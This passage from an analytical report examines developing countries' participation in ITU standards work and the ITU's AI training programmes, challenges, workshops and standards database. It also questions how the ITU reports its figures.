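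ITU's *Agenda, document allocation and work plan (Geneva, 26-30 January 2026)* (2026) lists 30 contributions to TSAG's January 2026 meeting. South Africa wrote two, and Sudan signed another with Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom. No other African country and no Latin American country signed any. Broadcom's European subsidiary signed seven, as many as all Chinese organisations together. TSAG deals with procedure rather than technical standards, so shares may differ in the study groups. However, anyone who wants to change the rules on remote participation has to do so in TSAG.

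Developing countries are better represented in leadership posts. TSAG's chair is from Saudi Arabia, and the nine vice-chairs listed in ITU's *Final List of Participants* (2026) included people from Senegal, Côte d'Ivoire, Uzbekistan and Brazil. Rapporteurs oversee the detailed drafting at the level below. In January 2026, the working party on procedure and planning had seven rapporteurs and associate rapporteurs, six from Ericsson, Nokia, ZTE and China Telecom and one from the US government.

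Vice-chairs don't always attend meetings either. The 2025 activity report lists 21 absences by vice-chairs at 11 study group meetings. The absentees came from countries such as Uzbekistan, Rwanda, Argentina, Türkiye and India, and none came from western Europe, North America or Japan. One was on maternity leave, and others may have lacked the money to travel. But if the ITU counts vice-chairs as a sign of progress, its count includes some who missed meetings.

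Developing countries that attend can make a difference. In January 2026, TSAG members disagreed over how much support a proposal for new work should need, according to ITU's *Draft Report of RG-WM meeting "Working Methods" (Geneva, 26-30 January 2026)* (2026). Canada, the United States, Sweden, Japan and several Western companies wanted to require backing from members in two different countries. Brazil, Nigeria, Sudan and Saudi Arabia, together with Russia, China and Chinese companies, thought any two members should be enough. The draft rules went forward with a note that the point was still contentious.

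The looser rule would mainly help countries with several active members, above all China. A small state whose regulator is its only participant would still have to find a partner abroad.

Some critics doubt that influence at the ITU is worth having. CircleID's *Minding the Gap at the ITU-T* (2013) called ITU-T "pretty much a shell" that industry had left for other standards bodies, and counted the BSG mandate among its strangest. Membership figures since then only partly support this. ITU-T's total membership rose from 455 in 2013 to 672 in March 2025, but the number of full sector members fell from 269 to 266. All the growth came from universities and lower-paying associates. ITU-T has therefore grown without winning back many large companies, and a developing country with one engineer has reason to ask which standards body she should work in.

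Better statistics on participation would help governments make decisions about standards work. In Resolution 44 the members asked for indicators of how well the programme works and for statistics on developing countries' involvement. The operational plan's indicators for 2026 break down leadership posts by countries' level of development, but give only totals for participants and contributions. Those totals could rise because Chinese or American companies sent more proposals, even if Burkina Faso's participation did not change. The plan also puts the risk of stagnating or falling participation at moderate to high.

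In August 2026 the bureau issued a circular announcing an evaluation of the programme and inviting members to take part (ITU, 2026). The evaluation could usefully track how many people returned after their training or fellowship, how many submitted a contribution, and how many had their wording included in the final standard.

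## AI training and access to published standards

The ITU also trains people who may never attend a standards meeting. These people matter to Jamoussi's argument because a country that wants to apply an AI standard needs engineers who understand AI and can access its text.

### The AI Skills Coalition

The ITU launched the AI Skills Coalition, a group of organisations that offer AI courses, at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2025. The partners supply training material, money and publicity, and the ITU runs the website that brings the courses together. At the launch, TechAfrica News (2025) reported that the online material would be free, with advanced certificates at "affordable rates". The coalition is part of AI for Good, whose annual summit Jamoussi manages. He is less closely connected to the coalition than to the BSG programme, which he has led.

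The coalition has grown quickly, judging by ITU's *AI Skills Coalition*, an article from early 2026, and the figures on its website in November, ITU's *Discover our impact*:

| | Early 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Partners | over 70 | 84 |
| Courses | over 180 | 247 |
| Languages | 13 | over 18 |
| Learners | 20,000 | over 36 million "reached" in 2026 |

The ITU had aimed to train 10,000 people in 2025, so 20,000 was double its target. The later figure is 1,800 times larger, which growth in enrolments can hardly explain. It covers everyone reached through "linked activities", a phrase the website does not define, and may include people using partners' own platforms. The ITU was planning to put some of its courses on Coursera, a commercial site with more than 160 million users. Until the ITU explains how it counted, 20,000 is the more useful number, though even that may include people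 who never finished a course.

Far fewer people may finish a training course than start it. The ITU Academy, the agency's main training platform, gained over 21,000 new learners in 2025 and issued just over 5,000 certificates between January and mid-November, according to ITU's *Capacity Development*. That is about one certificate for every four new learners, but the ratio is only a rough guide to completion because one person can earn several certificates and some will have gone to people who joined earlier.

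A certificate doesn't show that the holder's employer works any better either. In *Using Training to Build Capacity for Development* (2008), the World Bank's Independent Evaluation Group found that participants in the Bank's training usually learned something, but that the training improved what their organisations could do only about half the time. The study is old and did not cover the ITU, but the same difficulty applies to a three-day AI course for civil servants.

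The ITU has a partial answer. According to Digital Watch's *Upskilling for the AI era*, a speaker named as Martin, apparently Bogdan-Martin, said the coalition looks beyond participant numbers and tries to establish who needs which skills, and where. This should help it choose better courses, but somebody would have to follow up at the learners' workplaces some months later to find out whether the courses worked.

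Some partners ask learners to produce something, which is more informative than attendance. AI Academy Asia, for instance, trained more than 2,100 teachers and students in a year, and its programmes produced 241 final projects. An outsider could judge whether those projects work.

### The machine learning challenges

Jamoussi has also promoted the ITU's AI and machine learning challenges. He told Developing Telecoms in 2024 that the ITU sets a problem and gives participants a fixed time to build software that solves it. The ITU provides the computing through Amazon Web Services, so an entrant in Burkina Faso or Tunisia needs only "a laptop and a connection". He said this draws universities into open-source implementation of standards as well as into "paper standards".

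In *Standards help unlock trustworthy AI opportunities for all*, Lamanauskas said that one winning entry used neural networks to cut the energy consumption of 5G base stations by up to 20%. He did not say whether the saving came from a simulation or a working network. An entry like this is still better evidence of skill than a quiz score, but a contest like this attracts people who can program, so entrants will have had some of that skill already.

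Jamoussi said that the challenges had been engaging "close to 20,000 students and professors" from Nigeria, Tunisia and many other developing countries. The number is hard to check because he gave no dates or breakdown by country, and did not say what counted as engagement. If it refers to registrations, far fewer people probably submitted a working solution, as is usual in open online contests. Jamoussi's figure is separate from the coalition's count of 20,000 learners, which the ITU reported more than a year later.

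The cloud computing removes one obstacle during the contest, but a student who wants to keep developing her model afterwards will presumably have to find computing power elsewhere. Internet access is another obstacle, since 2 billion people were still offline in 2026, according to ITU (2026).

### Four workshops in Asia

The ITU combined AI training with lessons in its own procedures in a project called Artificial Intelligence Technology and Standards Capacity Building in Asia Pacific. Japan's communications ministry funded it with 150,000 Swiss francs for a year from February 2025, according to ITU's *Mapping of implementation of RI through projects in ASP*. The project had 19 beneficiary countries, from India to Tuvalu, so the funding averaged less than 8,000 francs per country.

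ITU's September 2025 slides, *Next generation regulations in the digital era*, list four workshops: one in Delhi for South Asia, one in Kuala Lumpur mainly for Southeast Asia, and national workshops for Bhutan and Cambodia. Eleven of the project's 19 beneficiaries are Pacific island states, but none of these workshops was for them. The project had more than four months left at that point, and its background study covered several of the islands.

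The Delhi workshop is the best documented. Jamoussi is linked to it through the BSG programme, whose coordinator, Robert Clark, taught much of the course. ITU's *Workshop on AI Standards for increasing the efficiency of telecommunications/ICTs* (2025) lists 76 participants from six countries but gives the number who "were trained" as 56. The list includes speakers and hosts, which probably explains most of the difference. Over three days, the trainees learned how ITU-T works, discussed an Indian standard for rating the fairness of AI systems, and heard from engineers who build AI for public services. On the fourth day they visited a government telecoms laboratory.

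The most practical part was a mock study group meeting. The organisers asked every participant to prepare a contribution and received five. Two came from Sathish Kumar, an Indian official who was also a speaker, and dealt with subjects that India had already taken to the ITU. One of these proposed a focus group on the cost of data services, although the ITU already had one. The other three came from Bhutan, Bangladesh and an Indian company.

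All the participants received certificates based on attendance, participation and online quizzes. Their feedback was positive, and most said they wanted to contribute to ITU standards. But the organisers collected this feedback at the end of the workshop, too early to find out whether any of them had contributed.

The organisers seem to have acted on criticism. Some participants found the programme too crowded and suggested moving the theory online to leave more time for role play. The Kuala Lumpur course four months later combined online and classroom teaching over 33.5 hours, according to ITU. In October, the Cambodian workshop again included role play, along with case studies from the region, according to *Secretary of State Sok Puthyvuth presided over the national workshop* (2025) by Cambodia's telecommunications ministry (MPTC).

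Two Indian speakers in Delhi showed how much more work a real contribution takes. Kumar said India's work on two Recommendations, on digital identity and data protection, involved coordinating with several study groups and settling disputes over terminology. Chandrakanta Rathore of TSDSI, India's telecoms standards society, described a proposal on remote-controlled robots that began as a national study. After comments from ITU experts, the team changed the focus and submitted a revised version in March 2025, which the experts were still discussing in May.

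India could continue this work because permanent organisations supported it. Bangladesh's regulator said the country was not yet a significant contributor to international standards. It told the workshop that Bangladesh hoped to contribute directly to AI standards in three to ten years, after setting up a national committee and testing laboratories. That timescale seems more realistic than expecting a four-day workshop to achieve this by itself.

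### What trained people still need

The same project paid for a study of 21 of the region's poorer countries, which identified internet access and skills as significant barriers to using AI. Internet use ranged from 18.4% of the population in Afghanistan to 77.4% in Mongolia. The consultant worked from published documents, so the study may understate what is happening in countries that publish little. In Delhi, Sri Lanka's regulator gave a similar account, listing poor infrastructure, a shortage of money, limited access to good data and a shortage of AI specialists, which is the only one of these problems that more courses would directly address.

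A regulator trained to test an AI system for bias also needs access to the system, data that resemble the local population and enough computing power to run the test. Participants at a July 2025 workshop, summarised in ITU's *AI Standards for Global Impact*, complained of limited and unequal access to AI models and said that differences in institutional capacity particularly affect emerging economies' ability to test AI.

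Someone also has to employ the people who complete the courses. If a ministry has no post for an AI specialist, training may mainly help its best engineer find a job at a bank or abroad. She would benefit, and the bank might too, but the ministry would be no better at applying standards.

The ITU has tried to bring governments, companies and experts together at regional events. It held AI for Good Impact India in 2024 at the Indian government's request, and scheduled AI for Good Impact Africa for 31 October 2025, the last day of a trade fair in Johannesburg. ITU (2025) credits the series to the AI for Good programme, not to Jamoussi personally, and reports no results for the Indian event. Such events can help a government find partners, but a record of later projects would be needed to show that they had.

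The AI for Good Lab is a newer, more ambitious scheme. Onoe announced in July 2026 that it would help developing countries connect AI solutions with skills, standards and policy. India is one of ten pilot countries, according to IANS's *India partners as pilot country with ITU to bridge AI gap* (2026). It hosted a workshop in October, where participants discussed a roadmap and the requirements for a "sandbox", a controlled setting where developers can check that a system is fair and safe before releasing it widely.

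India's communications minister, Jyotiraditya Scindia, told the workshop that turning ambition into impact requires skills, computing, data, institutions and connectivity. Jamoussi mentioned only a laptop and a connection, but he was describing what a student needs to enter a contest. The lab was still planning its work in October, so it is too early to say whether it will provide any of these things or mostly hold more workshops.

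### Free and paid standards

Engineers can obtain the ITU's standards more easily than those of ISO and IEC. Since 2007, anyone has been able to download nearly all ITU-T Recommendations for free, whereas ISO and IEC sell most of their standards. In the mid-2020s, ISO charged about 200 Swiss francs for ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI within an organisation.

A ministry can afford one standard at that price, but standards often refer to other standards, and ten of them would cost about 2,000 francs. That is a lot for a small company in Dhaka, and most students there could not afford it. But ISO gives away a small number of standards, and national standards bodies sometimes sell their own editions for less. When ISO, IEC and the ITU have developed a standard together, as with the main video compression standards, the ITU's edition is usually free, while ISO charges for its own.

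Joining the AI committee, SC 42, also helps, because its experts can read the drafts without buying them. ISO's president, Sung Hwan Cho, said in July 2025 that a third of the committee's members come from developing countries. Jamoussi could add to his case that taking part in the drafting makes the text easier for these countries to obtain.

The ITU's free Recommendations help less with AI than with telecoms, because SC 42 does more of the work on AI safety than the ITU does. A health or finance ministry may well have to pay for the texts it most needs.

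### The standards database

Jamoussi introduced and demonstrated the AI Standards Exchange Database, a website for finding AI standards from different organisations, at the AI for Good summit on 11 July 2025. Digital Watch's *High-level AI Standards panel* (2025) contains a transcript of the session. He said the work had begun the previous autumn, after UN member states called for cooperation on AI standards in the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital policy.

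According to ITU's *AI Standards for Global Impact* (2025), the database first covered the ITU, ISO, IEC, IEEE and the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's protocols. Onoe said that by July 2026 it also included ETSI and the South Korean body TTA. Users can search by keyword or industry. In the demonstration, a search for health standards brought up three from IEEE.

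At the launch, Jamoussi put the total at more than 700 AI standards and technical reports. The database also tracks standards still in development, so regulators may have fewer that they could apply today. Such totals depend heavily on what the publisher counts as an AI standard. In March 2025, Lamanauskas said the ITU had published 120 and was developing 130 more. By November, the ITU's total was over 470. The agency may have started a lot of new work in those eight months, but it probably also began counting more broadly.

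A common database is still useful because a small regulator can now search several organisations' work in one place, and a drafter can check whether someone else has already covered a subject. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, told the launch panel that the growing number of standards often confuses governments, and that some may overlap. Choosing between two overlapping standards still takes someone who understands both, and Jamoussi said that training connected with the database would follow in 2026.

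He also said that users could click on a standard and "have access to it", which may or may not mean the full text. He called the database a "gateway", and the standards bodies supply the entries, so it probably links to each publisher's page. If so, an ITU entry leads to a free download, and most ISO entries lead to a page that sells the standard. Our engineer in Dhaka could learn within a minute that ISO has published guidance on bias in AI, but then have to ask her employer to pay for it.
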